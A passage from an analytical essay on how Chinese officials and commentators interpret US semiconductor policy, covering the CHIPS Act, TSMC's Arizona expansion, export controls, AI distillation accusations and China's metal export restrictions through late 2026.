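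Sun and Wang (2022), in *U.S. CHIPS Act Serves No One*, make the opposite case from Peking University. They argue that a company thinking of building in America now "has to choose sides", and that Washington is using large subsidies to coerce and lure the world's leading chipmakers away from China. They trace the act's purpose to an earlier Senate bill, which they say aimed to build a supply chain without China and preserve American "technological hegemony".

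The claim that companies must choose sides is only partly right. Sun and Wang overstate the rule when they write that a company that builds a plant in China would be barred from any grant or tax break. A recipient may keep its Chinese plants and build some legacy capacity there. But a company that wants to open a leading-edge plant in both countries does have to choose between the Chinese plant and the American subsidies.

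An English reader may also mistake Sun and Wang's word "hegemony" for the dominance reading, but they are writing about who leads an industry. Other Chinese commentators used the word at the time, including Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade, who told the official news agency Xinhua that the act was "semiconductor hegemony" and that its guardrails were "poisonous". Sun and Wang also think the policy will fail. They expect it to reduce American companies' sales in China without seriously obstructing Chinese chipmakers. They predict that it will sink the American chip industry, which they would not do if they believed it would give the United States irresistible power. They attribute the act's passage partly to Democrats who wanted something to show voters before the midterm elections.

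Some Americans also worried about the law's limits on business in China. Thurston (2022), in the trade magazine EE Times, feared they would set American industry back. This slightly strengthens the containment reading, because a government that wanted only more factories at home would have less reason to attach terms that made its grants less attractive to the companies it was trying to recruit. Congress may have needed the terms only to win votes, but Beijing would find little reassurance in a law that passed because it was tough on China.

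### When the tools changed

Washington has since changed the policy in three ways. A tax law of July 2025 raised the credit from 25% to 35%. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel, the largest American chip manufacturer, for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was grant money that Intel had not yet received under the act, and the rest came from a programme to make secure chips for the military and intelligence agencies. Washington also doubled the tariff on Chinese chips to 50% in January 2025, and the investigation into legacy chips ended that December with a decision to add another tariff from June 2027.

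The first two changes are larger or different subsidies, while the tariffs are a restriction aimed at China. If Beijing mainly minds restrictions, its language should be harsher about the tariffs, and on the whole it has been. In January 2025, Chinese companies accused subsidised American rivals of selling legacy chips cheaply in China. The commerce ministry responded in the ordinary language of a trade dispute, saying that the companies had a right to ask for an anti-dumping investigation, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). When the ministry (MOFCOM) opened its own investigation into American chip measures in September 2025, it said that the tariff investigations and the export controls "constitute containment and suppression" of China's high-tech industries.

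Beijing had already linked chip subsidies to export controls in May 2023, when its representative told the WTO that combining the two was "Cold War-like and hegemonic behavior", according to Asia Business Daily's *China Criticizes US Semiconductor Law as "Supply Chain Disruption"*. The harsher wording of 2025 therefore probably reflects which measures Beijing was criticizing together more than a new view of American aims. It may also reflect bargaining, since the ministry opened its investigation the day before trade talks with Washington began in Madrid.

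These statements do not establish how Beijing reads the Intel stake. As a subsidy, the stake should draw the familiar charge of a double standard, which is easier to make now that Washington, like the Big Fund, holds shares in a chipmaker. American officials have also long distrusted Chinese chipmakers because of their ties to the state, the pattern that Kot described. A Chinese analyst can now distrust Intel for the same reason, because the American government is a major shareholder and the company has a contract to make chips for the Pentagon.

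## TSMC's plants in Arizona

Unlike Intel, which is American, TSMC is a Taiwanese company, and Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory. In May 2020 TSMC announced plans for a single $12 billion plant in Arizona, and by July 2026 its planned American investment had grown to $265 billion. Chinese officials have objected at almost every step, and they talk more about what Taiwan will lose than about what the United States will gain.

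### From one plant to a campus

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona had grown to $65 billion, with help from CHIPS Act grants, before the company added $100 billion in March 2025, according to Verdict's *TSMC adds $100bn to US Arizona plan*. On 15 January 2026, the United States and Taiwan signed a trade agreement through the offices that serve in place of embassies. IT-Online (2026) reported that Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan would guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit. In return, Washington would cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip capacity to the United States.

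The agreement soon looked shaky because it still needed the approval of Taiwan's legislature, and by early March the US Supreme Court had struck down the "reciprocal" tariffs that Taipei had made concessions to reduce. TSMC expanded its plans anyway, promising in July to spend another $100 billion on at least four more facilities. In November, according to United Daily News, Taiwan's economics ministry was still citing its commitments under the agreement, this time to justify possible limits on exports of advanced chips to the mainland.

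So far, TSMC has built much less than it has promised. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) describes one plant in production, which makes 4-nanometre chips (smaller numbers mean newer generations) and has begun to earn a profit. TSMC has finished the second building and expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. The third plant should receive its equipment that September, and the site for the fourth was being prepared. The latest $100 billion has no construction timetable. According to China News Service, by July 2026 Taipei had approved $44 billion of investment in TSMC's American subsidiary, about a sixth of the total pledged.

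In November TSMC also filed plans for a $22.6 billion site in Texas. The filing does not commit the company to build, and production there would not start until 2031 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*).

### Customers and tariffs

TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in July that the new plants would meet "strong multi-year demand from our leading US customers", according to Investing News Network's *TSMC Boosts US Presence with US$100B Arizona Investment* (2026). Those customers include Nvidia and Apple. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue that quarter.

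TSMC can also afford the move. It expects overseas plants to lower its gross margin by about two percentage points in 2026 and by three or four in later years, according to a NOWnews report on the company's October earnings call. The margin was 66.4% at the time.

American officials talk about jobs and a secure supply of chips. Raymond Greene, Washington's representative in Taipei, called the July investment "a powerful signal of the trust and confidence" between the two sides, according to Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026). *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the defensive case for producing chips outside Taiwan.

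Customer demand only partly explains the investment. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents the July investment as a result of the January agreement, which Washington had negotiated using tariffs as leverage. Less than two weeks before TSMC's announcement, President Trump had complained that Taiwan "took away" America's chip industry. Lien Hsien-ming, who heads the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, said TSMC's pledges had relieved considerable pressure on Taiwan, United Daily News reported. Beijing is therefore right that Washington applied pressure, though TSMC also had commercial reasons to build.

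The claim that TSMC is leaving Taiwan is weaker. Lien counted 12 advanced chip plants that TSMC was building or equipping, 10 of them in Taiwan. Downing's broader count, from November, was 13 plants under way in Taiwan and five or six overseas. Taiwan also gets each new process first. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips there in late 2025, so the Texas site would trail by more than five years. Lien thought fears of an exodus had some basis but were too simple, because the AI boom had given TSMC enough orders to expand in both places.

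### A vocabulary of theft and betrayal

China's Taiwan Affairs Office, the cabinet body that handles policy towards the island, often takes questions about TSMC at its regular press briefings. Its spokespeople have roughly the same standing as the foreign ministry's. They blame both Washington and Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing considers separatist. The phrases in the table come from Chinese reports and translations by Taiwan Security Monitor, a project at George Mason University.

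| Date | Spokesperson | Occasion | Characteristic phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | Zhu Fenglian | Taipei's use of TSMC to court Washington | "pledge of allegiance"; selling out Taiwan |
| 14 January 2026 | Zhu Fenglian | Reports of a coming trade agreement | "economic plunder"; "pledge of allegiance"; "pawn" |
| 21 January 2026 | Peng Qing'en | The signed agreement | "hollow out"; "hollow island"; "pawn"; "ATM" |
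| 4 March 2026 | Zhang Han | The Supreme Court's tariff ruling | "hollow out"; "selling out Taiwan"; "pawn" |
| 8 July 2026 | Chen Binhua | Taipei's approval of another $20 billion for Arizona | "pledge of allegiance" |
| 22 July 2026 | Zhang Han | TSMC's extra $100 billion | hollowing out; kneeling to America and selling out Taiwan |
| 2 December 2026 | Zhu Fenglian | The Texas filing | hollowed out; kneeling and selling out; "pawn"; "ATM" |

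"Pledge of allegiance" is a mild translation of the Chinese term *toumingzhuang*, which comes from old bandit stories in which a recruit commits a crime to prove himself to the gang. The term portrays the DPP as a party that robs its own people to win a foreign patron's trust. Four spokespeople have rotated through the same few phrases, so their seven statements provide little more evidence than one would.

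The spokespeople also inflate the cost. Peng called the January agreement a $500 billion investment, or NT$680,000 (about $21,500) for every resident of Taiwan, and described that sum as a "political donation" to the DPP's strategy (Li, 2026, *Taiwan-US trade deal slammed as 'sellout'*). But half of the $500 billion is credit guarantees, which cost taxpayers money only if borrowers default, and much of the rest is private companies' capital.

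On 6 August the overseas edition of *People's Daily* ran a long report from Taipei on the same theme. It accused the DPP of breaking a promise to keep the newest processes on the island. As evidence it quoted a former economics minister who had said that TSMC would not make 2-nanometre or 1.6-nanometre chips in America in 2026. The July announcement does not contradict him, because the new plants could not produce anything that year.

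### Complaints borrowed from the island

Much of this language comes from Taiwan. The first character of TSMC's Chinese name stands for Taiwan, and critics on the island replace it with the character for America, a joke that English-language reports translate as "USMC". Reporters at the Beijing briefings usually begin by citing such worries, and the spokesperson then agrees. The *People's Daily* report quotes a Taipei councillor, who once won an engineering award at TSMC, warning that packaging firms, equipment suppliers and engineers would follow the plants abroad.

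Taiwanese critics worry about the island's own security. Cheng Li-wun, who chairs the opposition Kuomintang, said that forcing technology, talent and capital overseas created a serious security crisis. Her party favours closer ties with Beijing and wants to defeat the DPP, but many people outside the party share the worry. Many Taiwanese believe in a "silicon shield", the idea that the United States will protect the island, and China will hesitate to attack it, because both need its chips. If America could get those chips at home, it would have less reason to protect Taiwan.

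Kuo Cheng-liang, a former legislator, made a different complaint in October, according to China Review News. He said that Taiwan gets nothing back from Washington. Taiwan had paid for 66 F-16 fighters and was still waiting for them, he said, and President Lai Ching-te could not even stop over in the continental United States. Unlike Beijing, which wants Taiwan to stop dealing with the Americans, Kuo wants Taiwan to get more in return.

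Taiwan's government responds that overseas plants diversify production without giving away the core technology. After the July announcement, the cabinet said it would work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

### Extraction, insurance or preparation for war

Like an ordinary chip subsidy, TSMC's Arizona plants change how many chips the United States can make at home. They also change what would happen in a war over Taiwan, so Chinese analysts can interpret them in three ways.

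The first view is that Washington is using its power over Taiwan, a dependent partner, to extract jobs, capital and know-how. That would be greedy but compatible with the competitiveness reading, since the United States would be pursuing ordinary industrial strength at Taiwan's expense. Beijing has an extra reason to resent it, because Chinese leaders expect to govern Taiwan one day and would inherit whatever industry remains.

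The second motive is insurance against a Chinese attack that cuts off Taiwan's chips. Chinese officials can hardly acknowledge it in public, since the danger would come from their own government.

The third possible purpose is preparation for a war in which Taiwan's plants are lost. At present, such a war would cut off chip supplies to American AI companies and everyone else. If Arizona could supply the American companies, the United States could keep building data centres. China would have only its own chipmakers, since American export controls would still keep it from buying the best chips elsewhere. The war would then widen the American lead in AI. A strategist in Beijing who already suspected a bid for dominance might conclude that Washington wanted to be able to fight such a war without stalling its AI buildup.

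American writers have supplied material for this suspicion. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in the US Army War College's journal that Taiwan deter a Chinese invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants. A Chinese reader could notice that carrying out the threat would hurt America less once it had plants of its own.

China could also draw a less alarming conclusion from the same facts. If the United States needed Taiwan's chips less, it might be less willing to fight for the island, as believers in the silicon shield fear. A Chinese government that cared only about taking Taiwan might therefore quietly welcome the Arizona plants.

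Whether the Arizona plants are meant as insurance or as preparation for war, they are a long way from serving either purpose. One plant on an older process cannot replace Taiwan, and finished chips also need advanced packaging, but the packaging facilities planned for Arizona are not yet open. Even meeting Lutnick's 40% target would leave most of the capacity in Taiwan.

### Strategic fear or a message to voters

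The Taiwan Affairs Office's statements look much more like an attempt to influence Taiwanese opinion than an expression of strategic fear. Such an attempt would blame the DPP, calculate the cost to each household and offer the mainland as a better partner, whereas strategic fear would probably lead the office to discuss wartime supply or American AI and address its demands to Washington. On 10 December 2025 the office called on "all sectors of Taiwan society" to oppose Lai's dealings with Washington, according to a translation by Taiwan Security Monitor. In June 2026 Chen Binhua warned that the island was losing its industrial advantage, then invited its companies to the mainland to "embrace the certainty of development", according to Global Times' *DPP authorities’ judicial abuse to undermine cross-Straits AI industrial chains*.

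The timing suggests a permanent campaign rather than one aimed at a particular vote. On 2 December 2026, four days after the date scheduled for Taiwan's local elections, Zhu Fenglian used the same phrases about Texas that her colleagues had used about Arizona in January. The next presidential election is not due until 2028.

Beijing's statements to Taiwanese voters about the Arizona plants are weak evidence of what it believes. Even if Beijing feared the plants, it would want the Taiwanese public to oppose them, and talking about lost jobs would serve that aim better than talking about war.

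A few of the spokespeople's phrases are more strategic. In January Peng said that Americans see Taiwan as a "pawn" for "using Taiwan to contain China", a "cash cow" for the arms industry and an "ATM" for bringing factories home, according to Taiwan Security Monitor. The first phrase is about containment, while the other two are about money. Zhu repeated "pawn" and "ATM" in December. Spokespeople mention containment more readily when they are discussing restrictions. On 4 November, when Taipei was considering its limits on chip exports to the mainland, Zhu said that no blockade or containment had ever held back China's progress. The CHIPS Act's guardrails had also drawn harsher language.

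Mainland scholars have occasionally gone further. Chen Wenling, chief economist of a government-backed think tank in Beijing, argued in a 2022 speech that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. She said the company was hurrying to move plants to America and that China must not let the transfer fully succeed. This is a strategic argument about Arizona, but it is one economist's view and concerns supply chains, not superintelligence. The Taiwan Affairs Office statements contain no such threat. Military journals would be the natural place to analyze how the Arizona plants affect a war, but no such article has entered the public debate, and a candid one might well circulate only inside the government.

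Beijing's handling of TSMC is slightly better evidence, because China could hurt the company. TSMC runs plants on the mainland, and its suppliers use Chinese rare earths, metals whose export Beijing controls. On 28 October 2026 a reporter asked Chen Binhua about claims that TSMC was looking for other sources. Chen said that the controls were meant to "regulate exports" rather than "prohibit exports", according to Global Times' *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives*. He did not hint that the supply depended on TSMC's conduct in Arizona. He blamed the industry's troubles on those who "attempt to contain the mainland's development", and invited Taiwanese companies to work more closely with the mainland.

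## American export controls on chips

Unlike the CHIPS Act's guardrails, the export controls apply to every seller. They exist to keep certain chips, and the machines for making them, out of Chinese hands, so Beijing can easily call them containment. Chinese observers must judge how far Washington means to go. American officials have given two justifications, one about weapons and one about the size of the American lead, and only the first has an obvious limit.

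### From chips to rented computing

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022. Sellers needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, parts for supercomputers or machines for making advanced chips. Americans needed permission to help Chinese plants produce such chips. The rule also covered some goods that foreign companies made with American technology. Washington pressed Japan and the Netherlands, which build much of the world's chipmaking equipment, to adopt similar controls.

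The 2022 rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips, because training a large model takes thousands of them working together. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, slowed the connections on its processors and kept selling them to China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test and limited processing power instead. A companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), tightened the limits on chipmaking machines.

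In December 2024, the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data, and to more chipmaking machines and software (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). It also added 140 organisations to its Entity List of foreign buyers that American suppliers need a licence to sell to (*Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024).

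In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers, required licences for advanced AI chips almost everywhere, and controlled the export of some models' weights. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most of it remained in the regulations until the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

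The same November rule closed a gap in the earlier controls, under which a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in a foreign data centre. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Data centres that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

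The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington suspects of passing them on to China. Sellers already needed licences to ship them to about 40 other countries. The bureau will judge applications from the data centres case by case, so the rule is not a flat ban, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out.

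### A justification with a limit and one without

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives a narrow explanation for the controls. In a later release, it described the rules of 2022 and 2023 as limits on China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". On this account, Washington does not object to a Chinese hospital or online shop having better chips, but it restricts sales to them because it cannot tell which chips will end up with the Chinese military.

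Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the broad reasoning three weeks before the first controls. He was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said American policy had once followed a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said this was no longer enough, and that in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a ..."

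Under the sliding scale, China could buy a better chip each time the United States moved on to the next one, so the gap stayed roughly constant while both countries advanced. The 2022 controls set fixed limits instead. If those limits stay in place while American chips improve, the gap grows every year without a new rule from Washington. And if the aim is the largest possible lead, no gap is big enough, because every chip China goes without adds to the lead. A Chinese company could hope to satisfy the narrow, military justification by staying away from the army, but it could satisfy the broad aim of the largest possible lead only by falling behind.

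The sentence was more alarming in context. Sullivan immediately turned to the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He said export controls had proved to be "a new strategic asset" for penalizing adversaries and wearing down their forces. In the same speech he said the CHIPS Act's $52 billion exceeded the real cost of the Manhattan Project, which a suspicious reader would remember even though he was comparing only budgets.

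Sullivan's sentence fits the containment reading as it stands. He was talking about a few technologies, before ChatGPT existed, and he did not announce a bid for dominance or mention a lead that would leave rivals unable to resist. To read the sentence as a bid for dominance, a Chinese analyst has to assume that a large enough lead in chips would produce an AI system no other state could withstand. Many people in American AI companies have since made that claim.

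American lawyers also see broad aims in the controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the December 2024 rules as aimed at "delaying China's development of advanced AI" and impairing its domestic chip industry. Morrison Foerster treats the whole series of controls as part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for both military and civilian AI. These firms advise exporters and have no reason to take Beijing's side, so a Chinese official who reads the rules the same way is doing more than repeating propaganda.

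*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of its latest rule, uses "super intelligence" for what earlier American rules called artificial intelligence, and applies the term to ordinary advanced chips and servers. An analyst in Beijing could quote the title as proof of an American bid for dominance, though that would read a lot into a change of name. But John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule as protecting American leadership in the race for super intelligence, and it is unclear whether he meant AI in general or AI that surpasses human intelligence.

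Washington has also not consistently pursued the largest possible lead. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but in August President Trump authorised them under licence. A government seeking overwhelming superiority would probably not sell its rival chips that could help it catch up, though one that wanted to keep China dependent on American chips might.

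### What Beijing calls the controls

China's leaders were quick to describe the controls as containment. The day after the first controls appeared, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of abusing them to preserve its hegemony in science and technology. According to the Chinese readout of their November 2023 meeting in California, Xi told Biden that suppressing Chinese technology was a way to contain China's development and deprive its people of their right to develop. Such a readout is about as authoritative as a Chinese text can be.

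Biden's officials answered such complaints with the slogan "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few sensitive technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. Xi rejected the slogan by name when he met Biden in Lima in November 2024, saying that a major country should not behave this way. Chinese readers who doubted in 2022 that the controls would stay narrow have been right so far. The controls first covered the fastest chips and the machines that make them, and by late 2026 they also covered memory, foreign-made equipment and computing time in third countries.

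A State Council white paper of April 2025 on trade with the United States discussed the controls only in commercial terms, listing them among the pressures that Washington had increased since the two governments signed a trade agreement in 2020.

China's foreign and commerce ministries both responded to the remote-access rule on 17 November 2026. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and disrupted supply chains. It promised countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced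 semiconductors* (2026).

The question put to Guo used the announcement's phrase "super intelligence", but he ignored the phrase, and the commerce ministry did not use it either. Both could have cited it as evidence that Washington was racing for superintelligence. The omission is only slight evidence against the dominance reading, since Trump was about to arrive in China for a summit and both ministries had reason to be restrained. The rest of the wording is uninformative because Beijing had called the CHIPS Act "economic coercion" in August 2022 and was using the same phrase four years and several rounds of controls later.

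Chinese experts quoted in the press mostly agree with the ministries about Washington's aim, but some think the policy is less planned. Chen Hong of East China Normal University described the November rule as part of a policy of "technological containment". He also thought Washington had issued it hastily, "driven by both domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting, although the rule was issued under the Commerce Department's name. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy for Biden's National Security Council, also attributed the rule to a domestic cause, the controversy over Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of Nvidia.

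Improvised controls can do as much damage as planned ones, but they are poor evidence of a bid for dominance, which would take years of steady purpose. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, believes Chinese officials attribute the latest curbs to divisions within the Trump administration and therefore want to protect Xi's relationship with Trump. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was less hopeful. He said in the same report that the summit would not change America's fundamental choice of strategic competition with China, a choice that would outlast any quarrel between departments.

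There is less commentary on Sullivan's speech itself. Lamb (2022), writing for the state broadcaster CGTN, linked it to an American national security strategy that he said reflected a Cold War mentality. Lamb is an Oxford graduate, and CGTN noted that the article gave his own opinion, so it is evidence of little more than what the broadcaster was willing to publish.

### Distillation and the charge of monopoly

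A company short of chips can save computing power by distilling another company's model. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers. AI companies everywhere do this, often with their own models. American officials object when Chinese companies do it to American models on a large scale, using false accounts to get around the owners' restrictions.

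The quarrel grew throughout 2026. In February Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, said it had linked more than 3.4 million interactions to Moonshot AI, a Beijing company. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused China of "industrial-scale" copying campaigns and wrote that companies relying on such copying should have little confidence in the results, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

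In July, after Moonshot released a strong model, Kimi K3, Kratsios alleged that the company had distilled an Anthropic model to build it and had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot denied that distillation explained the model's performance and credited changes to its architecture. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" (AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*).

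On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, since late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies acknowledged that distillation was a legitimate research technique and recommended ways for American companies to defend themselves.

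The commerce ministry replied at unusual length the next day. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) gives a full translation. The ministry called the accusation baseless and pointed out that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It objected that security agencies were serving the interests of private companies, some of which put "unfair terms" in their user agreements to exclude whole regions. It also accused Washington of using state power to protect its technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power and data, so that only the United States would benefit.

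The charge of monopoly is closer to the dominance reading than anything the ministries said about the chip controls themselves. A bid for dominance would need most of the world's compute, and a Chinese ministry is accusing Washington of trying to keep that share. In the version published in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the statement describes the American approach as one in which "the US alone wins".

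China's commerce ministry was describing a market monopoly, unlike the "strategic monopoly" in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is power over other states, including the power to disarm them. The ministry complained about unfair contracts, suppressed competitors and developing countries that would miss out on the technology, all of which are losses to shut-out customers or business rivals. It did not mention military force or Chinese survival, and it ended by offering talks on AI between the two governments. This fits the containment reading, with a stronger economic grievance than before.

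China's trade ministry may describe any danger in the language of trade, and officials who fear American domination may work elsewhere, so the ministry's wording is weaker evidence of Chinese motives than its later silence. In September it accused Washington of monopolising compute after an advisory that did not reduce anyone's supply of chips. In November, when a new rule cut Chinese companies off from much of the compute they rented abroad, it did not repeat the charge. If fear of an American compute monopoly had prompted the September statement, the ministry would probably have repeated it in November. Its behaviour is roughly what one would expect if it was defending its companies' reputations in September and smoothing the way to a summit in November.

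### Mistrust against denial

Paul Triolo, an American analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the controls create a danger of their own. He says the people who first proposed restricting compute wanted to stop anyone from misusing AI, but by 2022 they had narrowed the target to China. They now reasoned that whoever first reached AGI (AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks) would gain a decisive advantage, so the United States had to speed up its own companies and slow China's.

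Triolo believes that this reasoning becomes most dangerous as companies approach AGI. Nobody will know exactly how close a company is, and a government that expects to lose everything by coming second may consider attacking the leader's data centres. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, he writes, if it believed that American companies were nearing AGI with chips made there. Meanwhile, the controls discourage safety cooperation that might calm both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute making a similar point in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for a global slowdown and continued chip controls in the same essay. Lee asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if Washington wants Beijing's help with safety while restricting its compute.

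The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, makes the opposing case in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025). It argues that China wants advanced AI for its armed forces, so it makes sense to deny it the chips whatever Beijing concludes about American motives. Restraint would also earn little trust, because China set up the Big Fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its industrial plans in 2015, well before the American controls. On this view, relaxing the controls would let Chinese companies stockpile American parts and copy what they could while China continued its drive for independence.

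China was already pursuing self-reliance in chips in 2014, before the American controls of 2022, which weakens the claim that the controls caused that drive. The controls may still have heightened Chinese fears. A government that wanted its own chip industry for ordinary reasons in 2014 could have had much more urgent reasons after 2022.

Triolo is too quick to dismiss the military argument. He writes that China's leading AI companies have little or no connection to the armed forces, and that no military-linked Chinese company would send sensitive work to a foreign data centre. The second claim is plausible, and it makes the November 2026 rule hard to defend as a way to keep Chinese military work off rented American chips. But a civilian company could train a model in Malaysia, bring the weights home and publish them, and the army could then use the model without using a foreign server. That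 possibility is a reason to control rented compute, but it is also a reason to control nearly all Chinese AI, which would make the narrow justification as unlimited as the broad one.

FDD's brief begins with the Chinese army, then recommends controls because they delay China's frontier AI in general, give the United States time to deploy its own systems faster, and preserve the American advantage. A Chinese official could accept every factual claim in the brief and become more convinced that Washington was practising containment.

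Whether he would also conclude that Washington was bidding for dominance depends on whether he believes AGI would give a decisive advantage. Triolo, who has more reason than most to portray Beijing as alarmed, doesn't go so far as to say that it is alarmed. He thinks Chinese officials certainly know the American argument but, as of 2025, had probably not thought through its implications. If Triolo is right, Americans who defend the controls by appealing to a race for AGI are giving those officials a reason to conclude that Washington wants dominance.

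## What China's countermeasures reveal

Since 2023 China has retaliated against American chip policy, mostly by restricting exports of metals that American industry needs. From 2025 it also discouraged its own companies from buying AI chips that Washington was willing to sell them. The second policy reveals more, because it followed an American concession and deprived China's leading AI companies of chips they wanted.

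### Cheap retaliation

In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had failed a security review. Under the country's cybersecurity law, it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products, but it published no details of the security problems it had found. The order caused Chinese buyers little trouble, since two South Korean companies sold similar chips and Chinese memory makers wanted the business.

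In July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its own controls on chipmaking machines, Beijing announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and military electronics. China produced nearly all the world's raw gallium. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It also barred exports to the American military of any dual-use item (one with both civilian and military uses).

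China next restricted rare earths, a group of 17 metals, several of which go into powerful magnets. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them, including the dysprosium and terbium used in the magnets of electric cars and missiles. China was responding to President Trump's global tariffs, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), so the measure is weak evidence of how Beijing saw American AI.

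China loses some sales through these export controls and gives its customers a reason to find other suppliers, which American officials have been urging them to do. But the metals are a tiny share of Chinese exports, and a factory that can't get them may have to stop work, so this retaliation hurts foreign buyers more than it hurts China.

### A rule modelled on Washington's

The controls of 9 October 2025 were much more ambitious. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), issued with the State Council's approval, applied to goods made outside China. A foreign company would need a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, or parts containing them, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. The notice also covered the metal targets that chipmakers use to deposit thin films on silicon, and items made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology.

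The United States had long claimed a similar power over foreign goods made with American technology. Ten days before the Chinese notice, it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any subsidiary they owned at least half of. The Chinese notice used the same 50% threshold.

Officials would in principle reject applications involving foreign armed forces or weapons of mass destruction. They would decide case by case on supplies for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller and the most advanced memory chips, and for research on "artificial intelligence (AI) with potential military uses".

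This clause is the closest any of these measures comes to treating foreign AI as a danger, and it is milder than one would expect from a government that feared an American bid for dominance. Such a government would have reason to refuse supplies to the leading laboratories outright, even if their work had no obvious military use. Case-by-case review would let Beijing approve one shipment to TSMC and delay the next, which would help it bargain but could also help it cut off supplies to an American project later. The notice separately refused exports for "improving potential military capabilities", so an official who wanted to turn down an AI laboratory could probably have found grounds.

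The provisions on foreign-made goods would not take effect until 1 December, so Beijing had left itself time to trade them away when Trump and Xi held their planned meeting in South Korea at the end of October.

### A truce renewed two months at a time

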